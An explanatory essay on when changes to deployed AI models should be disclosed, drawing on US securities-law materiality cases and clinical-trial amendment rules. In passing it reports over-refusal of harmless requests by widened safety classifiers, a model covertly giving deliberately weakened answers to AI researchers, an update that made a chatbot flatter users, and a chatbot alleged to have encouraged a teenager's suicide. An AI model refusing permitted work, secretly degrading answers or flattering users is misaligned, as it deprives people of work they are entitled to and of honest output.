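# Materiality thresholds for disclosing changes to AI models

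## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what disclosing a change means

A materiality threshold is the line between changes that a developer must disclose and changes that it may make without telling anyone. Securities lawyers and people who run clinical trials have worked with such thresholds for decades, but the question is newer for AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep changing their chatbots and programming tools after release, often without changing the name. Some changes affect only speed, cost or skill. Others are value-relevant, meaning that they affect what a system prioritises, refuses, encourages or says on contested matters. Either kind of change is material if it is important enough, by a stated test and for a stated audience, to require disclosure.

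Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In July, a user who asked it to interpret lab results had a good chance of getting the answer from a different, less capable model. By the second week of August, the same question was far more likely to be answered by Fable 5 itself. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had retrained the automated screen that checks for biology questions, and that in its tests about 85% fewer such questions were diverted to the weaker model. Harmless programming requests, however, were flagged more often than before when Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity screen, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had suspended the model because of a US export-control order.

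Anthropic published the biology change in a blog post and in a parenthesis on a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The parenthesis gives 6 August as the date for Anthropic's own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". So for a time, Fable 5 behaved in two different ways under the same name, depending on where a customer had bought access.

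Different users needed different information about the change. A patient with a lab report perhaps needs a one-line notice in the interface. A company that tested Fable 5 for a clinic in July and designed its product around the refusals needs the date of the change and some idea of which questions now pass the screen. A government biosecurity tester would want to try dangerous requests against the new screen, and would learn little from the blog post.

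### Where developers can make changes

When people use a deployed AI system, they interact with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model itself) and the prompts, classifiers, routing and settings around them. Developers can change any of these.

A plain account of the training side comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter and placate users. OpenAI takes a base model and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, some by human writers and some by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether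 it fits OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. Both the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that results. OpenAI gives no formula, but if the total score is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one signal's score and each w its weight, then adding another signal dilutes the rest even though nobody has touched them.

A single ChatGPT update bundles many such adjustments. Engineers test minor changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one candidate model and evaluate it with automated tests, hands-on sessions by staff, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. A rule requiring disclosure of "each change" would have to specify whether it means each adjustment or each combined update.

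A reward signal can have odd effects. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words. Training data can spread such a pattern further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

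A company can also change a model's weights without new training by storing them at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. This is called quantization, and it can affect the model's behaviour, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what companies disclose after release. The study found that the hosting company Together AI publicly named the compressed format in which it ran one of OpenAI's open models, while its rival Groq did not disclose the precision at which it served the same weights.

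The remaining components are separate from the model's weights. A classifier, such as the biology screen on Fable 5, is a separate, usually smaller model that scores requests or answers and can block or redirect them. For the August version, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, used them to produce new training data, retrained it, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

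The refusal threshold is the degree of suspicion at which a system declines a request. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. For cybersecurity on Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than at any earlier launch, so the system refused more harmless requests. A better classifier and a looser threshold can both reduce refusals, and they look the same to a user. Anyone worried about misuse would want to know which change caused the drop, since loosening the threshold without improving the classifier also lets more of the dangerous requests through.

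A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, capping most final answers at 100 words. Together with other prompt changes, the line lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Changing a default setting can have a similar effect. In March, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. They could have switched back to high, but most stayed on the default.

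Finally, a router chooses which model answers. OpenAI (2025) described one that picks out sensitive parts of a ChatGPT conversation, such as signs of acute distress, and sends them to its reasoning models. OpenAI later sent some of these parts to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, instead. A person in distress could get a different kind of reply from one month to the next without choosing a different model.

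### Model, system and surface

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, through further training, quantization or distillation (training one model to imitate another). System-layer changes alter the prompts, classifiers, routing, tools, document retrieval, the amount of computation allowed for each answer, or the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The surface layer covers differences between the ways of accessing a model, chiefly the chatbot and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). It also covers switching from one model to another during a conversation.

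Some changes fit more than one category. Lowering the default reasoning effort was a system-layer change, but it also created a difference between surfaces because it affected Claude Code and not the API. A Fable 5 fallback is both a routing decision and a mid-conversation replacement. The categories are still useful because a rule written for one layer may not cover a change in another. A rule about the model's weights would cover new training data and new reward signals, which reach users only through the weights, but it would not have covered the biology update, ChatGPT's change of router destination or either of the Claude Code changes.

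### Names, versions and specifications

Version names give some protection. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the developer can point at a new version. In Anthropic's older scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot in that line. The company dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onwards, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the belief that such names are aliases as a common misconception. Google offers "stable" names, whose models "usually don't change", and "latest" names, which it moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

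A date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. In May 2025, Google redirected the 03-25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview to the newer 05-06 version. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, told developers this in one sentence near the end of a launch post, adding that they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model. The change was good news for developers who wanted better code, but less welcome to any who had chosen a dated name to avoid changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a single name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

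A deployed system can change even when its model snapshot is fixed. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally producing "minor differences in observable behavior". The biology update cut diversions by about 85% under an unchanged name, which is hard to call minor.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update in two ways. In their main text it is a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". To score companies, they use a stricter wording, under which a behavioural or system change is silent unless some disclosure links it to a specific named version and an effective date. Applying the first wording requires deciding what "materially" means. The second avoids that problem, and a vague post about "improvements"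 would not satisfy it. It is the better working definition for changes that affect behaviour. Under it, the August biology update was not silent for people using Anthropic's own apps. Whether it was silent for customers of the other cloud services, whose dates Anthropic had left open, depends on what they heard later.

A behaviour specification is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is separate from the biology classifier's rules that Anthropic also calls a constitution. An entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that clarified, among other things, how an assistant should handle false premises and what sort of relational conversation is appropriate with teenagers. Readers can learn from the revision what OpenAI now intends,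 but not whether or when any deployed model began to act differently. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour while the specification stays the same.

### Four separate questions

People arguing about disclosure tend to treat four separate questions as one: whether a change is material, whether anyone has a duty to disclose it, to whom, and in how much detail.

Whether a change is material is a separate question from whether the developer has a duty to disclose it. A change may matter a great deal to people whom no law or promise entitles to hear about it, and a developer may commit to reporting changes that hardly matter. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to communicate about its updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", which is a duty with no materiality test. Later in the same post, it makes a narrower promise that does include such a test, saying it will try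 to tell people about even small changes where these could "meaningfully change" how they interact with the chatbot.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows why it matters whom a disclosure reaches. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the system gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers, whose work it targeted, objected loudly, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Although the information was already public, a researcher looking at a weakened answer could not have known it had been weakened. A threshold based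 on the share of traffic would probably not have required Anthropic to disclose the restriction.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but thought it would have been much better to drop that category of refusals entirely. No disclosure rule would have resolved this objection, because it was to the refusals themselves.

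Disclosing more detail is not always better. The exact rules of a biology classifier would help a government tester evaluate it, but they would also help someone disguise a dangerous request. This is one argument for giving different audiences different levels of detail.

Developers already disclose changes in public logs, which are dated lists that anyone can consult. OpenAI keeps release notes for its models and a separate *Changelog* for developers, in which one entry records that the alias gpt-5.6 points to the model gpt-5.6-sol. The weakness of a log is that people have to check it to learn of a change.

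A notice goes to the people affected. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers using its older image models on 2 June 2026 that it would remove those models on 1 December. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a dialog inside Claude Code. When Fable 5 passes a question down to another model in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. By contrast, when OpenAI was testing ChatGPT's router in autumn 2025, the router could switch models for a single message, and The Decoder reported that users found out only if they asked.

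A confidential report goes only to a regulator or another public body. Anthropic's voluntary undertaking of June 2026 is close to this. The company will notify US government counterparts of significant misuse patterns and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that they can test them independently. The undertaking does not commit the company to informing users. An on-screen label shows users which model answered, but not whether the boundary has moved since last month.

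### Too much and too little

Each ChatGPT update combines many small adjustments, and companies retune prompts and classifiers between updates. If a developer disclosed every change, its staff would have to spend time describing each one, and readers would have to find the few that concerned them. The paragraph in the 319-page system card gives some idea of how hard that search might be. Critics found the paragraph within hours, but a great many experts were reading about that launch. A routine edit to a system prompt would attract far less attention.

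If developers don't disclose changes, people keep relying on outdated information about the system. The clinic's supplier has test results from July for a product that behaves differently in August. Regulators and researchers similarly rely on published safety evaluations of systems that may have changed since. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that none made enough information public for an outsider to confirm that the evaluated system was the one in service.

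A threshold is meant to avoid both outcomes, but if it is applied to one change at a time, it can miss silent drift, the sum of many changes that are each too small to report. The developer also has to predict a change's effects, because it must decide what to announce before seeing how the change works in use. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

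## The securities-law test: would a reasonable investor find it important?

Company managers have a similar problem when they decide what to tell shareholders. They know more than the people who rely on them, they may prefer to withhold bad news, and they often have to decide before the outcome is clear. US courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, have spent about fifty years working out a materiality threshold for these decisions. It rests mainly on a handful of Supreme Court rulings.

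### The total mix

In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder's family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC to National. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement (a document asking for their votes) recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were.

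SEC rules forbid leaving a "material fact" out of a proxy statement if the omission makes the rest misleading. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "material" meant. The appeals court had included every fact that a reasonable shareholder might consider important. The Supreme Court changed "might" to "would", holding that an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The test does not require proof that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking. The Court also phrased the test as a substantial likelihood that disclosure would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to investors.

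The Court chose the higher bar because it worried about too much disclosure as well as too little. Companies can owe large sums over a misleading proxy statement, so if trivial omissions could make them liable, managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". But managers also control what goes into the statement, so courts should resolve doubts about a fact's importance in the shareholders' favour.

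One of the omitted facts was that National's president chaired TSC's board. The proxy statement had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and listed its nominees along with their jobs at National, so the Court declined to find the missing title so obviously important that a judge could rule it material without a trial. It added in a footnote that if the statement had left out the stake and the nominees, the omission would have been material as a matter of law.

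The other main dispute was over the omission of an investment bank's valuation. The bank had called the terms fair, citing a "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares. Part of the payment was in National warrants (rights to buy National shares later), which traded at $5.25 but which the bank valued at about $3.50. At the lower value, the premium on TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2% based on November prices, but it was 14% based on prices from early October, before TSC's shares rose. The Court left the question for a trial. How serious the omission looked depended on which date's share prices were used, and the same difficulty arises with AI models, where a change could be measured against last week's version or last year's.

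### Events that may never happen

The TSC test is easiest to apply to facts that are settled. It is harder to apply to merger talks, because they often collapse. Basic Incorporated, which made materials for the steel industry, began talking to Combustion Engineering about a merger in 1976. In 1977 and 1978, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. Then in December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

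In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when an event may or may not happen, its materiality depends on how likely it is, weighed against how large it would be for the company. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree in principle on price and structure.

The Court gave no formula or threshold, but a rough approach is to multiply an event's probability by its size. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and its managers think there is a 10% chance that a buyer will pay $150 million for it. The expected gain is 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million, or 5% of the company's value. A 90% chance of winning a contract worth $1 million in profit has an expected gain of $0.9 million, or less than 1%, so the merger matters more even though it is much less likely. The Court quoted with approval a remark that being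 bought out is the most important event in a small corporation's life, "to wit, its death", so talks about it can become material early. It suggested judging the probability of a merger from evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations.

Lower courts had defended the agreement-in-principle rule with three arguments that an AI developer could easily repeat. The first was that news of tentative talks might mislead investors. The Court replied, borrowing from another judge, that this treats investors as "nitwits" who can't understand that deals fall through. The second was that early disclosure might wreck the negotiations. The Court said this bears on whether a company has a duty to speak yet, not on whether investors would care. The third was that a clear rule is convenient. The Court thought that any rule that makes a single fact decisive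 must cover either too much or too little. A numerical trigger for model changes is likely to face the same criticism.

Statistical significance is one possible bright-line test for materiality. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy whose nasal sprays brought in 70% of the company's product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company did not disclose reports that users had lost their sense of smell. When investors sued, it argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant.

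In 2011, the Supreme Court unanimously let the investors' lawsuit against Matrixx proceed. The ABA Journal's *Investor Suit over Disclosure of Zicam Side Effects Gets Green Light* quotes the Court's conclusion that the materiality of side-effect reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* summarises the reasoning that medical experts and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. Materiality depends on the "source, content, and context" of the reports. An AI developer could be in Matrixx's position if its tests found no significant change in a chatbot but it held a few credible reports that the chatbot had begun to encourage delusions. It couldn't dismiss those reports just because there were few of them.

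### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants make these judgements constantly, so they have looked for a numerical threshold. Under a common one, an error that changes an item in the accounts by less than 5% is immaterial unless it involves egregious circumstances, such as self-dealing by senior managers. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is staff guidance and not a formal rule, accepts 5% as a first step but rejects relying on it alone.

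The staff's example is a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4%, or two cents a share. That implies true earnings of 50 cents a share and reported earnings of 52. If analysts had predicted 51, the error, though below 5%, would make the company appear to have beaten a forecast it actually missed.

The staff listed several circumstances that can make a small error material. The error may hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations or a change in the earnings trend, turn a loss into a profit, or affect a significant part of the business. It may also affect whether the company complies with a regulation or a loan agreement, increase managers' pay, or conceal an illegal transaction. An error in something the company can measure exactly is also harder to excuse than the same error in an estimate.

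Managers can't make errors immaterial by deliberately keeping each one just under 5%. The staff reasoned that managers who do this presumably believe the figures matter to investors, which is evidence that the figures do matter. In practice, managers also use the test's flexibility to argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year.

A company that finds several errors in its accounts has to assess each one alone and then all of them together. An error that is material alone stays material even if another cancels it out. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. Errors that are too small to matter alone can also add up to something material, within one year or over several.

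Both checks would be useful for AI models. Suppose a developer makes its model refuse more questions about medicines and fewer about weapons, and the overall refusal rate stays at 3%. Anyone looking only at the average would see no change. The check on accumulated errors addresses silent drift fairly directly. By analogy, a developer would have to compare today's system with last week's and also with the last one it properly described.

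### Material facts that a company can keep to itself

The test does not oblige a company to publish every material fact. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored products including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping organisation adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

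In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even when another rule required the company to speak. Moab, an investor, had sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that a separate SEC rule, Item 303, required Macquarie to report known trends likely to have a material effect on its revenue. Half-truths do violate Rule 10b-5(b). The Court illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake: not telling his parents is pure silence, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth. The SEC can still punish companies for breaking Item 303 itself, and a different law makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a share offering.

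By the same logic, an AI developer that publishes no release notes has, at most, made a pure omission. A developer that retrains the classifier in front of its model and then tells customers "the model is unchanged" has told a half-truth. A threshold for material changes would not affect the silent developer until a law, a contract or a promise required it to disclose them.

A company can disclose a fact but put it where few people will look. The *TSC* decision offers some protection against this, since the Court gave weight to how prominently the proxy statement displayed National's stake. The share price also protects investors who don't read the filings. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the price of a widely traded share reflects most public information, and quoted a lower court's description of the market as the investor's "unpaid agent". If one analyst finds a damaging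 sentence deep in a filing and sells, the price moves for everyone.

A chatbot's users have no such agent. Critics found a paragraph about weakened answers in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, and other users learned of it only because those critics complained in public.

### A clock that starts with the company's own decision

The company usually decides whether an event is material, and a rule on cyberattacks that the SEC adopted in July 2023 depends on this decision. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a public company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. The four days start when the company determines that the incident was material, which may be well after the attack or its discovery. If a company finds a break-in on Monday 2 March and concludes on Friday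 13 March that it is material, it has until Thursday 19 March to file. The rule makes a narrow exception where publishing the details would seriously endanger the public or national security.

A company could get around the deadline by putting off its decision, so it must decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but changed the wording after commenters raised concerns about timing. In a statement on the rule, the SEC (2023) explained that the decision needs "an informed and deliberative process". According to a summary on JD Supra, the agency would consider it unreasonable for a company to postpone a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. It would also be unreasonable to extend internal deadlines for assessing an incident, or to change the criteria for passing incidents up to the people responsible for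 disclosure, in order to support a late decision.

Companies that depend on someone else's systems have a lighter burden. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*, they must disclose the information available to them but need not ask the supplier for more outside their regular channels of communication. If the same approach applied to AI, a company that sold a medical tool built on someone else's model would not have to look beyond what the developer chose to send it.

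Starting the clock when the company decides a model change is material gives developers time to find out what an update does, which they often can't predict. But a developer that never investigates never faces a deadline. A company will often notice a cyberattack without looking for it, but it may not notice a change in how its chatbot talks to grieving people unless someone is measuring it. A version of the rule for AI would probably need to require the assessment within a fixed time after release.

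The SEC has been trying to reduce disclosure requirements in 2026. By June it had proposed rescinding its 2024 climate rules, which never took effect, as 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* reported. On 16 September it proposed abolishing its rule on shareholder proposals and streamlining proxy disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes another proposal to reduce what companies must disclose about executive pay.

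These proposals would shorten the list of things companies have to report. They would not change the definition of a material fact, because that comes from the Supreme Court. But a company can often withhold a material fact if no reporting requirement covers it, so a shorter list would still leave investors with less information.

### From shareholders to users

Applying the TSC test to a model change requires substitutes for its parts, starting with the investor. The "reasonable investor" is a workable fiction because most investors want roughly the same thing, a good return. People who use AI models want different things, and a change that is vital to a patient may be irrelevant to a programmer. Choosing among these audiences is a large question, so it is simplest to begin with one, a company that has built a product on the model.

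An adapted test also has to replace the shareholder's vote with a different decision. TSC's shareholders voted once, on a known date, on a single proposal. The company with a product has no equivalent moment. After a change, it can carry on as before, rerun its tests, rewrite its prompts, warn its customers or move to a competitor's model. A person using a chatbot only has to decide how far to trust the answer on the screen. Both are deciding how far to rely on the system, so the test might read: a change is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable person who relies on the system for a given purpose would consider the change important in deciding whether, or how far, to go on relying on it.

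The drop in code quality after Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompts in April 2026 would easily pass this test, at least for programmers. The 100-word cap on answers is a harder case if judged on the day Anthropic introduced it, when it might have looked like a minor instruction about length. Unlike shareholders, who could vote no, users of a hosted chatbot usually can't refuse an update. Unless the developer keeps the old version available, they can only respond to the news by becoming more careful or leaving.

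The total mix is easier to adapt. For a model, it would include the release notes, the behaviour specification and whatever users can observe. If OpenAI's Model Spec already says that the assistant will decline a kind of request, disclosing an update that makes it start declining adds little to what readers know. Disclosing an update that moves the model away from the specification adds much more, because careful readers would otherwise believe something false.

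Finding a substitute for the share price is much harder. The 41% fall in Macquarie's shares is strong evidence that investors cared about the news, although the SEC staff called the expected market reaction "too blunt an instrument to be depended on" by itself. AI developers have only complaints, cancellations and ratings, all of which come from people who have noticed something. Someone whom a chatbot has started to flatter may well rate it more highly than before, even though its behaviour has got worse.

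A developer's decision to withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, is better evidence because reversing course is disruptive and embarrassing. But a withdrawal comes only after the harm. Running the same prompts on the old and new versions and comparing their behaviour can give an answer before release, although someone still has to decide how much difference is too much.

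Without prices, there is also no common unit for weighing probability against magnitude. Suppose a developer that handles a billion conversations a week is about to adjust a reward signal. The change is certain to make answers slightly shorter, and there is a 1% chance that it will also make the model encourage a dangerous decision in three conversations per 100,000, up from one. If it did, there would be 20,000 more dangerous conversations a week, so the expected increase is 200. In the merger example, one could compare $5 million with $0.9 million, but here one has to compare 200 dangerous conversations with a billion slightly shorter ones. Most people would say the dangerous ones matter more. The method can rank clear cases like this, but it doesn't produce a threshold.

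The developer's own conduct may be easier to check. In *Basic*, the Court treated high-level interest in the merger as evidence of how likely it was. Senior staff asking for extra safety tests before an update, or arguing over whether to release it, similarly suggests that the developer thought the change could matter.

### Using investors' filings

Another option is to keep the reasonable-investor test and apply it to AI through the reports that listed companies already file. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief for the US-based Social Science Research Council. They want the SEC to publish guidance on which AI issues are material, create a Form 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on the one for cyberattacks, and require a standing section on AI in annual reports. They also want it to keep bringing cases against companies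 that make misleading claims about their AI.

Under this proposal, a company would have to file only if a change to a model, or a model's failure, meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends.

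Before that point, companies would watch for warning signs and pass them to their lawyers. Some signs are numerical, such as a statistically significant change from the historical rate at which a system produces harmful output or users get around its safeguards. Others are changes to an AI system's objectives, guardrails or policies that the company expects to affect harmful output or its own exposure to regulators. Strauss and colleagues say these signs inform the judgement but do not determine it, which is consistent with the ruling against Matrixx.

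But statistical significance could raise too many alarms at this scale. Suppose a system's rate of harmful answers rises from 100 to 101 per 100,000, and the developer compares 100 million conversations before the change with 100 million after. It would count about 100,000 harmful answers in the first period and 101,000 in the second. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 450, so the increase of 1,000 is significant at the usual 5% level. Hardly anyone would call the increase important just because it is statistically significant.

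Strauss and colleagues also collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about commercial matters, such as licensing a model or buying computing capacity, and few mentioned safety or guardrails. Of the filings with enough text to classify, a small language model rated about two-thirds as positive in tone. The largest technology companies filed very few, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft. Annual reports do mention AI as a risk, but often in boilerplate.

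OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the brief appeared in October 2025, so they were outside the regular reporting system. Strauss and colleagues therefore also proposed reversing changes from 2012 that had made it easier for large companies to stay private. One of those changes raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register, from 500 to 2,000 in most cases. A developer that lists its shares would have to file reports even without this reform.

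Even so, a listed developer's reports could leave out changes that matter a great deal to users. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter might change how its free chatbot responds to people in acute distress, affecting one conversation in a thousand. Free users pay nothing, so the direct effect on sales would be about zero. Even if those conversations earned as much as any others and the developer lost all of them, its quarterly revenue would fall by $10 million, or 0.1%, which is a fiftieth of the accountants' 5%. Conversely, investors would be very interested in a change that cut the model's computing costs by a fifth, though users might never notice it.

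Some of the qualitative factors in the SEC staff's bulletin would narrow this gap, because a change that broke a regulation or hid a failure could be material however small it was. But the staff wrote the bulletin for errors in financial statements, and it expressly does not address whether investors might care about something for non-financial reasons.

Harm to users can still become important to investors if it leads to lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers. Strauss and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google*, in which the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot's messages encouraged a teenager to kill himself. A US court let the case proceed in May 2025. A company facing a suit like this may have to disclose the legal risk to investors, but that disclosure would come too late to help the person using the chatbot.

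## The clinical-trial test: does the amendment affect safety, rights or the evidence?

Shareholders misled by a company can sue for their losses afterwards, but damages are less use to someone who has taken a harmful dose of an experimental drug. The rules for clinical trials therefore usually require the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) to get permission for an important change before making it. A change's importance depends mainly on what it is likely to do to the participants and the data, whereas in *TSC* importance depended on what a reasonable shareholder would think.

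### What a protocol is for

Every clinical trial follows a protocol, a document that specifies who may join, what dose they take, which safety tests they have, which result will count as success and how the data will be analysed. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board or IRB) must approve the protocol before anyone enrols. The international standard for running trials, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026), gives a protocol two purposes: protecting participants and producing reliable results. Changing the protocol during a trial can defeat either purpose.

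An amendment can endanger participants. A higher dose may cause side effects that nobody is checking for, and if the trial drops a blood test, doctors may miss the first signs of liver damage.

An amendment can also damage the data, which is less obvious. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people with severe hypertension and by 4 in people with mild hypertension. The sponsor enrols 200 people with the severe form, finds recruitment slow, loosens the entry criteria and enrols 200 with the mild form. The average effect is now (200 × 10 + 200 × 4) / 400 = 7 points, which is wrong for both groups. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, a review of trials that change while they are running, calls this a "moving" target population.

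A sponsor could also change its measure of success after seeing some of the results. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the sponsor can choose among five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking positive by luck. The chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A dated protocol lets outsiders see which outcome the sponsor chose beforehand.

### What counts as an important change

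Under section 312.30 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which changes require an amendment depends on the phase of the trial. In Phase 1, when researchers give a drug to a small number of people mainly to see whether it is safe, the sponsor must file an amendment for any change that "significantly affects the safety of subjects". In Phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works and produce evidence that more people rely on, the sponsor must also file one for any change that significantly affects the scope of the investigation or its scientific quality.

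The full text, available as LegalFix's *§ 312.30*, gives examples. Any increase in dose beyond the current protocol requires an amendment, but only a significant increase in the number of subjects does. Adding or dropping a test to catch a side effect also requires one. A sponsor can't avoid filing by arguing that the change makes the trial safer. Google took nearly the opposite approach to its Gemini redirect, which it presented simply as an improvement.

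*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) uses one definition for all trial phases. A "substantial modification" is any change, made after the authorities have approved the trial, that is likely to have a substantial impact on the subjects' safety or rights, or on the "reliability and robustness" of the data. The word "likely" means the sponsor has to judge the change before seeing its effects. Because the definition includes rights, a change can be substantial even if it puts nobody's health at risk, for example if it lets the sponsor share medical records more widely.

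The ICH guideline's rules for ethics committees require prior approval for every change to the protocol unless it removes an immediate hazard or involves only logistics or administration. A sponsor who is unsure about a change would therefore have to ask for approval, whereas under the US and EU definitions the same sponsor could decide that the effect was too small to count.

The drug itself can also change during a trial. If the formulation changes significantly, the guideline says that before anyone takes the new version, the sponsor should have results from any studies needed to check whether the body will absorb and process it differently. Quantization, which makes an AI model cheaper to run, is a fairly close parallel, because only testing can show whether the quantized model still behaves the same way.

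### Approval, notice or a record

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which took effect in the UK on 28 April 2026, sort changes to trials into tiers. A single threshold would force regulators to treat a new dose and a new telephone number alike, or to ignore one of them. Most of the examples below come from *Clinical trials for medicines*, the accompanying guidance from the UK drug regulator, the MHRA.

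| Tier | What puts a change there | What the sponsor must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | Likely substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the data | Get approval first, normally within 35 days | A new dose |
| Route B substantial modification | On a fixed list, or already approved in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the US, with no new significant safety concern | Get approval first, but the MHRA can give its part automatically within 14 days | A change to the other medicines participants may take |
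| Modification of an important detail | No significant impact on safety or rights, but the authorities should know | Make the change and notify them | A longer trial with no longer treatment |
| Minor modification | Everything else | Make the change, keep a record and produce it on request | A change of technical equipment |

Route B is meant to reduce delays without removing the approval step. In a pilot, applications took seven days on average, according to MedRegs' *Route B substantial modifications* (2026), a post on the MHRA's blog. Some changes on the Route B list are not small, such as a change to the trial's primary objective. But only the MHRA's part of the review is automatic, and the ethics committee examines a Route B change like any other.

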